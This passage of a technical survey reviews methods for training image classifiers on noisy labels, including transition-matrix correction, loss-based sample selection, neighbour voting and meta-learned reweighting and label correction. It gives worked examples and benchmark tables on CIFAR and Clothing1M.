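In practice nobody knows the matrix, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it in a first round of training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, find the image to which the network gives the highest probability of that label.
3. Treat that image as a perfect example, one that certainly belongs to the class, and copy the network's probabilities for it into the class's row of the matrix.
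4. Train again with the corrected loss.

If 40% of trucks carry the label "automobile", the network should give a perfect example of a truck 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "automobile", which is the "truck" row. The method needs a perfect example of every class and a network that estimates the noisy posterior well. If the network has memorised the image's label and gives "truck" 0.99, the estimated row shows almost no noise, and the correction has almost no effect.

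Assuming that the dataset contains perfect examples removes the need for known noise rates or trusted labels. Without this assumption, many pairs of a matrix and a clean posterior fit the noisy labels equally well. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama choose among these pairs using the fact that label noise brings the posteriors of any two images closer together. The posteriors of an image that is certainly a cat and one that is certainly a dog are a distance of 1 apart on clean labels, and 0.56 apart after 40% symmetric noise. They therefore train the classifier and the matrix together and reward predictions that differ strongly from image to image. They prove that this recovers both as the data grow if the dataset contains perfect examples of every class, though the method never has to find them. The method also avoids the overconfident first network because it never estimates the noisy posterior directly.

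### Why the exact matrix is not enough

Researchers long blamed the weak results of forward correction on badly estimated matrices. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by supplying the exact matrix. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked early and then fell, and after long training the network was no better than one trained without correction.

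This happens because each image has only one recorded label. For the cat labelled "dog", the forward loss is 3.0 when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, but it falls to −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the network becomes certain that the image is a dog. Patrini and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average over many possible labels for the same image, but a large network can lower the loss by memorising the one label it sees. Feng and colleagues prove that, under symmetric noise, a network that fits its training set completely makes the same predictions with or without the correction.

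They also report a way to delay this, which has two versions. FEC freezes features that a network learned without labels and trains only a linear layer, using forward correction and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. JEC starts from the same features but trains the whole network. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
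|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 87.2 | 46.6 | 19.9 | 10.2 |
| FEC (frozen features) | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 52.7 | 44.1 |
| JEC (whole network) | 88.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 93.1 | 64.9 | 50.1 | 16.2 |
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 93.4 | 74.6 | 60.2 | 31.5 |

Forward correction alone helps only with asymmetric noise, by about two points. DivideMix is ahead everywhere except at 90% noise, where the frozen features do better, so Feng and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they call their two versions fully competitive with methods that select clean images. Mixup alone reached 87.1% on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise, so it accounts for most of JEC's gain there.

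Forward correction does have an advantage when images have more labels. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten, forward correction's accuracy approached that of a method that picks out every correct label, and its confidence was better calibrated.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, use the reverse posterior, the probability of each clean class given the recorded label and the network's prediction, to resist memorisation. Their method, SPMR, selects images whose most probable class under this posterior differs from the recorded one. At 40% symmetric noise on ten classes, this happens only when the network rates another class more than 13.5 times as likely as the recorded class. At 80% noise, the threshold falls to 2.25 times because the label is weaker evidence.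 SPMR then pushes the favoured class's score above its strongest rival's until it leads by a fixed margin. The push is proportional to the gap between the two most probable classes, so it has hardly any effect on near ties.

With the exact matrix, SPMR raised forward correction's accuracy from 68.4% to 75.4% on CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric noise, and from 24.9% to 31.8% on CIFAR-100. With a matrix estimated from the noisy labels, the CIFAR-10 gain was smaller, from 66.7% to 71.6%. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.0%. SPMR uses 1,000 trusted images, but only to choose its settings.

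In the study's test on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the reverse posterior and the network's own top prediction disagreed on about 3,180 of the conflicting training images. Across all the conflicting images, the reverse posterior was correct for 74.6% and the network alone for 60.8%, a difference that added 1.3 points of test accuracy. For cases like a cat and a dog, the matrix shows which mistakes are plausible. Under symmetric noise, every mistake is equally plausible, and the reverse posterior and the network always pick the same class.

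### Sorting images by loss

A network learns the common pattern of a class before it memorises exceptions, so a mislabelled image tends to have a high loss early in training. Small-loss selection keeps the images with the lowest losses and treats their labels as correct. Co-teaching, an early version, trains two networks, and each picks low-loss images from every batch for the other to learn from.

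Sun and colleagues point out that Co-teaching keeps a fixed share of each batch, even though the noise rate varies between batches. With 40% noise overall and batches of 128 images, the number of wrong labels averages 51 and typically varies by five or six by chance. They also point out that high losses have several causes, including hard images with correct labels and web images that belong to none of the classes.

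DivideMix (2020) does not need a fixed share. After a short warm-up on all the labels, it computes the loss of every training image and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses, one for the low losses and one for the high ones. The mixture gives each image a probability w of having a correct label. Suppose 60% of the losses belong to a curve centred at 0.4, the rest belong to one centred at 2.4, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with a loss of 1.0 then has w = 0.97, and one with a loss of 1.5 has w = 0.40.

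DivideMix keeps the labels of images with a high w, blending them slightly with the network's prediction. It replaces the other labels with pseudo-labels, each computed by averaging two networks' predictions for several altered views of the image. Each network trains on the split made by the other, so that its own sorting mistakes do not feed directly back into its training.

These scores were the ones to beat for years, but PLReMix and UniCon have since passed DivideMix at 50% to 90% symmetric noise on both CIFAR datasets. DivideMix also trails newer methods on photographs from web searches. Sun and colleagues report an average accuracy of 80.4% for DivideMix and 87.1% for their own method on three collections of aircraft, birds and cars. On a 50-class set of web photographs, with the same ResNet-50 network, DivideMix reaches 76.3%, DivideMix with contrastive pretraining 79.4%, and Sun and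 colleagues' method 82.3%. Later methods still fit a two-part mixture, as DivideMix does, to decide which labels to trust.

### Votes among similar images

The labels of images with similar features provide evidence about an image's clean label that its own loss does not. Suppose that the ten images with the most similar features are all cats, and that 40% of labels are wrong at random. On average, six of the ten are labeled "cat", and the other four labels are spread over nine classes, so they rarely agree enough to outvote "cat". If the errors are independent, "cat" gets more votes than any other label 97% of the time, while a single recorded label is right only 60% of the time.

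The vote fails when the noise is heavy. At 80% noise, only two of the ten neighbours carry the label "cat" on average, and another class often gets two or three votes by chance. "Cat" wins outright only 26% of the time, hardly better than the 20% chance that the image's own label is right.

An image's clean label can be estimated as the class with the nearest prototype, where a prototype is the average feature vector of the many images given that label. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, cats are still the largest group among the images labelled "cat". The other nine classes pull the average in different directions, so the prototype still leans towards cats.

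Huang, Zhang and Shan, in *Twin Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels*, build on this idea. Their method, TCL, trains one network with two outputs: a feature vector, which it learns with a label-free contrastive loss, and class probabilities, which it learns from the labels. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each class, compute a centre and a width from the features of all the images, weighting each image by the network's probability that it belongs to the class.
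2. Calculate how strongly each image belongs to each centre, by taking the similarity to the centre, dividing it by the width and applying a softmax.
3. Read off the share that falls to the recorded class. If a picture has similarity 0.9 to the cat centre, 0.5 to the dog centre and 0.1 to the rest, and every width is 0.1, the label "dog" gets a share of only 2%.
4. Fit a two-part mixture to these shares over the whole dataset, which gives each image a probability w that its label is right.
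5. Set the training target to w times the recorded label plus 1 − w times the network's prediction. With w = 0.2, a label "dog" and a prediction of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the target is 0.72 "cat" and 0.28 "dog".

DivideMix checks whether the network has fitted a label, while TCL checks whether the label fits the image's place among all the others. TCL computes its centres from the whole dataset, so a small neighbourhood full of wrong labels does less harm. It takes the target for one altered view of an image from the other view, and adds a term that stops the predictions from collapsing into a single class. Huang and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement over earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise. TCL estimates the clean labels without any trusted ones.

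Sun and colleagues' method, Jo-SNC, also works without a clean set, and combines the network's prediction for an image with the labels of similar images. It measures the distance between the image's predicted probabilities and its recorded label on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts this from 1 to get an agreement score. With an unsmoothed label, the score is 0.95 if the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, and 0.04 if it gives 0.01. An image counts as clean if its score is above a threshold that follows the average for its class. It also counts as clean if its ten nearest neighbours all share its label and have a high average score.

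The neighbour rule is strict, so it can rescue a few hard images but probably contributes little when noise is heavy. If label errors are independent, ten neighbours of the same class all have the right label only 0.6% of the time at 40% noise and 11% of the time at 20% noise. The treatment of images that fail both tests depends on how much the predictions for two altered views differ. If the predictions agree, a slowly updated copy of the network supplies a pseudo-label that favours the copy's top few classes. If they disagree, the image may belong to none of the classes, and the network learns only which class the image is least likely to belong to.

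On CIFAR-100 with a seven-layer network, Jo-SNC reached 59.9% accuracy at 50% symmetric noise and 43.5% at 80%, compared with 17.0% and 4.4% for plain training. The best of the other methods compared reached 35.2% at 80% noise.

### When similar images share the same mistake

A vote among an image's nearest neighbours works only if the label errors are independent. With instance-dependent noise, similar images tend to have the same wrong label. If annotators mistake 60% of fluffy grey cats for dogs, most of a fluffy grey cat's neighbours will be labelled "dog", and counting more of them makes the wrong result more likely. Comparing the image with class centres is less affected, because most other cats have correct labels, but it also fails if fluffy grey cats lie closer to the dog centre than to the cat centre. When two classes are easily confused, the vote can fail even with correct labels,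 because an image near the boundary has neighbours from both classes.

To measure this, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, had AI models label several datasets, ran correction methods on the results, and counted the labels that were still wrong instead of measuring test accuracy. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels and also includes Clothing1M, whose errors come from shop websites. CANOLA is Nguyen and colleagues' own method.

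| Dataset | Before | Neighbour vote | Network's own predictions (SELC) | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45, aerial photographs | 35.9 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 21.2 |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 30.1 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 21.8 |
| OrganAMNIST, medical scans | 76.2 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 66.9 |
| Clothing1M | 38.3 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 28.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, text | 40.0 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 35.9 |

Neighbour voting removed only a small share of the errors in the image datasets, and it added eight points of error on the text dataset. Even the best method left more than a fifth of the labels wrong in every row of the table. One aerial photograph of a meadow was labelled correctly but looked like a forest, and neighbour voting and the two other rival methods all changed its label to "forest".

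### Confirmation bias

A model that uses its own predictions as training labels also trains on its mistakes. If a network mistakes a meadow for a forest, it learns the wrong label, grows more confident in it, and makes the same mistake on similar images. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Heavy label noise makes it worse because the network's first predictions are poor. Easy images with wrong labels also make it worse because a network can fit them early.

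The SELC method in the table starts mixing predictions into the labels at an estimated turning point, just before memorisation begins, and continues at every epoch. The predictions are still immature if the estimate is too early, and already contain memorised errors if it is too late.

CANOLA starts changing labels only after the training loss settles. It trains two networks, one on every image and one only on images whose recorded label agrees with the predictions, and uses the second to estimate a transition matrix. It then trains with that matrix on the whole dataset and moves each label part of the way towards the prediction. If each step moved a label halfway, a "dog" label with a steady prediction of 0.9 "cat" would be 0.45 "cat" after one round and 0.675 after two, so a single bad prediction can't overturn a label. CANOLA needs no trusted labels, and on average it removed about a quarter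 of the errors.

Most of the other methods have a similar safeguard. DivideMix uses two networks, TCL uses two views, Jo-SNC uses an averaged copy of the network, and SPMR pushes less when the evidence is nearly tied. These safeguards make errors less likely to feed back into training, but two networks trained on the same wrong labels can still make the same mistake.

### Closed-loop correction with trusted images

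Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, use 5,000 CIFAR images with trusted labels to train a small network that corrects noisy labels. The trusted images have no noisy labels, so they first simulate them. Their classifier has two final layers on shared features, and one of them learns to predict the recorded labels, including the mistakes. For a trusted image, this layer predicts the label the image would probably have received. The correcting network learns to predict the true label from that simulated label and the image's features, and they then apply it to the entire training set. The classifier trains on the corrected labels, its features improve, and the cycle repeats every five epochs after a 40-epoch warm-up.

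The training label is a weighted average of every version so far, including the original, to keep a bad round of corrections from spreading. The weights are chosen to work best on a fifth of the trusted images, held out from the correcting network's training. Lin and colleagues prove that the best weighting is never worse than any single version, since it could put all its weight on that version. The proof assumes perfectly chosen weights, but in practice they are chosen using 1,000 images or fewer.

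On CIFAR-10 with 60% instance-dependent noise, the method finished training at 85.2% test accuracy, against 39.7% for plain training. With 60% asymmetric noise, it reached 93.0%, against 70.2%. At that rate, the wrong label is more common than the right one, so only the trusted images can reveal the true class. Lin and colleagues do not report what share of the corrected labels was right.

They also cut the clean set to 1,000 images, ten for each class of CIFAR-100. The table gives each method's highest test accuracy during training and its accuracy at the end, in per cent.

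| Method | 60% symmetric: highest | 60% symmetric: end | 60% instance-dependent: highest | 60% instance-dependent: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.9 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 22.6 |
| Closed loop, latest correction only | – | 21.5 | – | 41.5 |
| Closed loop, weighted average | 47.9 | 43.5 | 48.1 | 46.5 |

With symmetric noise, using only the latest correction left the classifier worse than plain training, which is consistent with error amplification. Averaging over versions doubled its accuracy. With 5,000 trusted images, averaging helped much less, adding 3.6 points at 60% symmetric noise and nothing at 60% instance-dependent noise.

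Under symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy peaked six points above the closed loop, so someone with 1,000 trusted images might do better by using them to decide when to stop training. Early stopping would not have helped under instance-dependent noise, where cross-entropy never got above 27.3%.

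## What does meta-learning align when a few labels are trusted?

Meta-learning aligns the gradients from noisy training images with those from a clean set of trusted images. A training image gains weight when learning its recorded label would also lower the loss on the clean set. Newer methods use the same signal to rewrite labels. The signal is strongest early in training, and it can mislead if the clean set leaves out a class.

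### A trial step before the real one

Each round of training takes one batch of images with noisy labels and one batch of clean images. Every noisy-labelled image i has a weight wᵢ, and gᵢ is the gradient of its loss. The round has four steps:

1. Move a copy of the network's parameters θ one step on the weighted batch, to θ − η Σ wᵢgᵢ, where η is the learning rate.
2. Measure the copy's average loss on the clean images.
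3. Work out how this loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Throw the copy away and take the real step from θ with the new weights.

This is a form of bilevel optimisation, in which one problem (finding the weights that give the lowest clean loss) contains another (training the network with those weights). Solving it exactly would require training the network to the end for every candidate set of weights, so the method uses a single trial step to approximate the rest of training.

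The third step follows from the chain rule. Raising wᵢ by a small amount ε moves the copy by −ηεgᵢ. If G is the gradient of the clean loss, that loss changes by −ηε(G·gᵢ). A gradient step of size α on the weights therefore gives

new wᵢ = wᵢ + αη(G·gᵢ).

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point the same way, so an image gains weight if its label pulls the network in the same direction as the clean images do.

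### Similar features, similar errors

In the final layer, the gradient for class c is the prediction error, q(c) − y(c), times the feature vector h. For a training image i and a clean image j, the dot product of the two gradients is

(hᵢ·hⱼ) × Σ_c (qᵢ(c) − yᵢ(c))(qⱼ(c) − yⱼ(c)).

The first factor is the similarity of the features, and the second is the agreement between the prediction errors. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of product for every layer of a fully connected network.

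Suppose there are ten classes and an untrained network gives each a probability of 0.1. If two images have the same label, the dot product of their errors is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. If their labels differ, it is 2 × (−0.9 × 0.1) + 8 × 0.1² = −0.1. Now suppose a training image has similarity 0.8 to a clean image of its true class and 0.1 to a clean image of another class. Its score is the sum, over the two clean images, of similarity times the dot product of the errors. With the correct label, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.71. If the image is mislabeled as the other class, the score is −0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01, which is still positive, so the wrong label is not suppressed.

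The small positive similarity to the wrong class causes this. Subtracting 0.1 from both similarities makes the scores 0.63 and −0.07. A clean set with one image from each class has the same effect without subtraction, because the errors on a balanced set add up to zero, so a constant added to every similarity cancels out.

| Recorded label | Two clean images | Two clean images, 0.1 subtracted | One clean image per class |
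|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Class of the second clean image | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Any other class | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

### New weights for every batch

Ren and colleagues start all the weights at zero in every batch, so the trial step doesn't move the copy and the scores come only from the derivative. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum. A batch with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 gets weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training because it needs extra passes through the network and a second-order derivative.

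Ren and colleagues tested their method of weighting training images on CIFAR, with 40% of the labels flipped evenly to other classes, 1,000 clean images and a Wide ResNet-28-10 network. It reached 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.3% on CIFAR-100. Training with random weights, redrawn without using the clean images, reached 86.1% and 58.0%. Random weights therefore achieved nearly all of the gain over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 without the clean images. Ren and colleagues suggest that these weights act as a strong regulariser.

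The clean set matters more when all the wrong labels are the same class. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped to a single class and ten clean images per class, a smaller network reached 69.5% accuracy with random example weights and 86.7% with meta-learned weights. But stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same clean images reached 85.2%. On CIFAR-100, the meta-learned weights had a larger lead over early stopping and fine-tuning, 59.3% to 55.2%.

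### Meta-Weight-Net

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, that takes an image's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The clean images train this network through the same trial step, and each training image pushes the network's output up or down in proportion to the gradient agreement derived above. All images with the same loss get the same weight, so the network may be unable to distinguish a hard image with a correct label from an easy one with a wrong label.

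The learned curve from loss to weight depends on the dataset. With 40% uniform noise, the weight fell steadily as the loss rose, a softer form of small-loss selection. With correct labels but classes of very unequal size, the weight rose with the loss, because high losses then tend to belong to rare classes. On Clothing1M, the weight first rose and then fell as the loss increased. The weights also changed more smoothly during training than those of Ren and colleagues.

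With 1,000 clean images and Wide ResNet-28-10, Meta-Weight-Net reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100 at 40% uniform noise. Shu and colleagues report 86.9% and 60.8% for Ren and colleagues' method. The CIFAR-10 comparison may slightly favor Meta-Weight-Net, because its randomly drawn labels can match the true class, while the 86.9% is identical to the figure Ren and colleagues published for noise that always changes the label to another class.

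GLC makes simpler use of the clean images than Meta-Weight-Net, by estimating a transition matrix from them. When labels flipped to two particular classes at a total rate of 40%, GLC scored 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 62.2% on CIFAR-100, against 87.5% and 58.6% for Meta-Weight-Net. This noise depends only on the class, so a transition matrix can describe it.

### Three phases of training

Both papers prove that the gradient of the clean loss shrinks towards zero, but this doesn't rule out memorising wrong labels. A 2022 result by Zhai and colleagues suggests that reweighting is often pointless in very large networks, because they eventually fit every image whose weight stays above zero. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues point out that this argument fails if the weights of mislabelled images reach exactly zero, and prove that this can happen.

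Their theorem describes three phases:

- **Alignment.** All weights start at one half. Those of correctly labelled images rise to 1 and those of mislabelled images fall to 0.
- **Filtering.** The weights stay there, and the network learns only from correct labels until it has nearly fitted the clean set.
- **Post-filtering.** The errors on the clean images are now so small that approximation errors can outweigh the signal, and nothing guarantees that the weights of mislabelled images stay at zero.

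The proof covers two-class problems with labels +1 and −1, squared loss, and very wide, fully connected networks that initially predict 0 for every image. In these networks, the similarity between two images' gradients hardly changes during training. The theorem assumes that this similarity is above a margin γ for images of the same class and below −γ for images of different classes. At the start of training, the score of image i is the sum of yᵢyⱼ × similarity over the clean images j. Every term is positive if the label yᵢ is correct and negative if it is wrong, so the +0.01 in the earlier example can't occur.

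The alignment phase takes about 1/(mαηγ) steps, where m is the number of clean images. More clean images shorten the phase because the update sums the clean losses rather than averaging them. The theorem also requires the step size for the weights to grow as the learning rate shrinks, so that the weights settle before the network's predictions have moved far. The filtering phase ends when the clean error is on the order of η + (width)^(−1/4). Halving the second term takes a network 16 times as wide.

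Real features don't satisfy the assumption about signs. In Fan and Li's measurements, even images of unrelated classes had an average similarity of 0.44 after training on clean labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore relax the assumption, requiring only that the similarities lie on either side of some constant and that the errors on the clean set average out to about zero. A balanced clean set meets the second condition at the start of training.

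The ten-class example with one clean image per class shows how the signal fades late in training. Once the network gives every image's true class a probability of 0.99, the score of a correct label has dropped from 0.63 to about 0.0001, and that of a wrong label has shrunk from −0.07 to about −0.008. Zhang and colleagues saw all three phases in an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, where the weights of mislabelled images drifted slightly above zero late in training. This experiment tests the mechanism in a setting close to the theory, but the theorem does not cover convolutional networks with a hundred classes.

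### A cheaper way to compute the weights

The theory says that the weights depend on similarity and label agreement, so Zhang and colleagues compute these directly and skip the trial step. Their feature-based reweighting (FBR) works as follows:

1. Subtract the average feature vector of the clean images from all features, and compute the similarity of each training image to every clean image.
2. For each training image, average the similarities by class and subtract the second-highest average from all of them, so that only the best-matching class stays positive.
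3. Multiply the similarities to clean images of the recorded class by λ₊, and the others by −λ₋.
4. Add everything up, move the weight by a multiple of the sum, and clip it to between 0 and 1.

The last update in the paper has a minus sign, which would lower the weights of correctly labelled images. A plus sign matches the theory.

With the suggested defaults, λ₊ = 1 and λ₋ = 1/(C − 1) for C classes, the second step has no effect when the clean set is balanced, because the amount it subtracts cancels in the sum. For example, if a cat image has average similarities, after centring, of 0.7 to clean cats and 0.2 to clean dogs, the wrong label "dog" gets a score of 0.22 per clean image in a class and so gains weight. With λ₋ = 0 it would get 0. Zhang and colleagues recommend adjusting the settings gradually during training, and with a balanced clean set the second step matters only once they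 leave the defaults.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the updates raised the weights of most correctly labelled images and lowered the weights of most mislabelled ones. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-34. In the last row, the gradient of the network's output replaces the features, which is closer to the theory but takes more computation.

| Method | Clean labels | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric |
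|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | no | 89.3 | 83.3 | 88.4 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| FINE | no | 91.0 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, end of training | yes | 85.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | yes | 91.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| FBR | yes | 92.3 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 73.4 | 65.4 | 73.2 |
| FBR, gradient features | yes | 91.4 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 73.1 |

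FBR had 2,000 clean labels, 200 per class on CIFAR-10 and 20 per class on CIFAR-100. Most of the methods it beat, including FINE and Co-teaching, had none. Its lead over FINE therefore reflects both the method and the clean labels, and it does not lead FINE on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise. Clean labels alone aren't enough, though, since BHN, another method that relies on them, scored between 48.2% and 64.1% on CIFAR-100, below FINE in every setting.

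Meta-Weight-Net is the fairer comparison because it also learns from a clean set. Compared with Meta-Weight-Net's best epoch, FBR's accuracy is one or two points higher on CIFAR-10 and six to twenty points higher on CIFAR-100. Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy falls by 4.5 to 11.7 points after its best epoch, as expected from the post-filtering phase, although the experiment doesn't show that this phase is the cause.

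FBR's 73.2% on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise is hard to explain. It is almost the same as FBR's score at 20% symmetric noise and eight points above its score at 50% symmetric noise. A perfect filter would keep 300 images per class at 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 400 at 20% symmetric noise and 250 at 50% symmetric noise, so one would expect the score to fall somewhere between the other two. On the noisiest human labels, the gains were smaller. FBR scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10 and 64.7% on CIFAR-100, against 83.8% and 61.2% for the best rival on each. On Clothing1M, FBR reached 74.2% and BHN 73.3%.

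### From weights to corrected labels

Reweighting can only remove a wrong label's influence, but the same trial step can also show which label would have been better. If the training target for an image spreads probability over the classes, the derivative of the clean loss gives a score for moving probability to each class. In the example with two clean images, these scores are again 0.71 for the true class, 0.01 for the second image's class and −0.09 for each of the rest. Reweighting uses only the score for the recorded label, while correction uses the scores for all ten classes.

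In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2019) describe a method called MLC. A small network takes an image's features and its recorded label and returns probabilities for every class, which the classifier uses as its training labels. After the classifier takes a training step, its loss on the trusted labels is used to train the correcting network. Unlike Meta-Weight-Net, the correcting network can treat two images with the same loss differently, because it takes their features as input.

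MLC looks ahead several training steps, usually five, and approximates the derivative through them. The number of steps made no difference at low noise, but more steps helped above 60% noise. With 1,000 clean images, Zheng and colleagues report accuracies averaged over two types of noise and ten noise levels:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Weight-Net | 65.1 | 40.0 |
| GLC | 86.6 | 50.5 |
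| MLC | 86.8 | 53.7 |

These averages favour correction, because at the highest noise levels nearly every label is wrong and reweighting has few correct ones to keep. The comparison with GLC, which estimates a transition matrix once, is more informative about meta-learning. Learning a corrector instead gained only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and about two points on Clothing1M, where it reached 75.8% against 73.7% for both GLC and Meta-Weight-Net. But Zheng and colleagues list 50,000 clean images for Clothing1M, and their figure for Meta-Weight-Net equals the one that Shu and colleagues published with 7,000, so extra clean labels may account for part of the difference.

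MLC's corrector takes its features from the classifier it is supposed to correct. Taraday and Baskin argue in *Enhanced Meta Label Correction for Coping with Label Corruption* that this leads to confirmation bias, so they give the corrector its own feature extractor. In their method, EMLC, the corrector predicts a label, and a gate sets how much weight that prediction gets relative to the recorded label. The clean images also train the corrector directly. To train the gate, EMLC corrupts the labels of half of each clean batch and trains it to identify the wrong ones.

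Taraday and Baskin also compute the derivative exactly for a one-step look-ahead. Cross-entropy is linear in the target label, so the computationally heavy second-order term splits into a product of two first-order terms. The whole computation takes about three times as much compute as one ordinary backward pass. Looking ahead k steps requires storing k + 1 copies of the classifier. On Clothing1M, EMLC took half as long per epoch as its baseline and beat the previous best accuracy by 1.5 points. The table gives test accuracy (%) under symmetric noise.

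| Dataset and noise rate | MLC | EMLC, one step | EMLC, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 92.6 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 88.1 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 77.4 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 67.9 | 90.7 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 66.5 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 52.4 | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 18.9 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 14.2 | 54.0 | 52.5 |

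One-step EMLC loses only about one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when label noise rises from 20% to 90%. This suggests that it depends little on the recorded labels, so its gain over MLC can't be credited to a better derivative alone.

### Aligning the clean and noisy objectives

Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, avoid differentiating through the training step. Their method, EBOMLC, has two losses: F on the clean images and G on the training images with corrected labels. It takes one step on G and records how much G fell, a quantity called Q. The classifier and the corrector then both move against the direction

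∇F + ξβ∇Q, with β = max(δ − (∇F·∇Q)/|∇Q|², 0),

where ξ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25. If a step on the clean loss already makes enough progress on Q, β is zero and the update follows the clean images alone. If the two gradients conflict, β grows so that the classifier doesn't stop learning from the large training set.

The "alignment-aware" part of EBOMLC changes which parameters are used to measure conflict between the objectives. The standard rule takes the dot product over the parameters of both networks, so a conflict in the corrector's parameters also raises β and pushes the corrector further in the noisy direction. EBOMLC uses only the classifier's parameters. Suppose |∇Q|² is 1, the classifier's part of the dot product is 0.1 and the corrector's part is −0.2. The standard rule gives β = 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, while EBOMLC gives 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. EBOMLC therefore aligns two objectives, whereas reweighting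 aligns single images with the clean set.

EBOMLC also protects the classifier from memorising the clean images by computing the clean loss on a blend of 20% classifier prediction and 80% corrector prediction. Without these changes, the fast update reached only 62.6% to 67.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 regardless of the noise, and at most 17.0% on CIFAR-100. When the classifier's share of the blend was 80%, accuracy collapsed at 80% noise.

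Nguyen and Ta reran the older methods with the same small network, ResNet-32, and gave 1,000 clean images to the methods that need them. The table gives test accuracies in per cent and training time relative to EBOMLC.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 80% uniform | 40% flip | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 80% uniform | 40% flip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 78.0 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 48.6 | 1.69 |
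| Meta-Weight-Net | 71.6 | 48.4 | 84.8 | 52.6 | 18.9 | 45.4 | 1.89 |
| MLC | 86.1 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 39.1 | 15.6 | 57.5 | 2.28 |
| GLC | 86.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 23.3 | 47.6 | 0.33 |
| DivideMix | 85.2 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 56.1 | 11.2 | 48.1 | 1.12 |
| EBOMLC | 89.6 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 58.2 | 35.4 | 58.1 | 1.00 |

EBOMLC has the best results in most columns and takes less than half as long as MLC. GLC is three times faster than EBOMLC and comes within 1.5 points of it at 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-100. At 20% flip noise, GLC beats EBOMLC on both datasets. The timings don't include ordinary training, so we can't tell how much longer EBOMLC takes than training with no correction for the noise.

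These scores are comparable only with each other. At 40% uniform noise, Meta-Weight-Net scores 71.6% here and 89.3% in its own paper, which used a much larger network. At 80% noise, DivideMix scores 77.7% here, far below its published 93.2%, partly because Nguyen and Ta used a small network and no extra augmentation. The ranking might change with stronger training.

### How many clean images, and which ones

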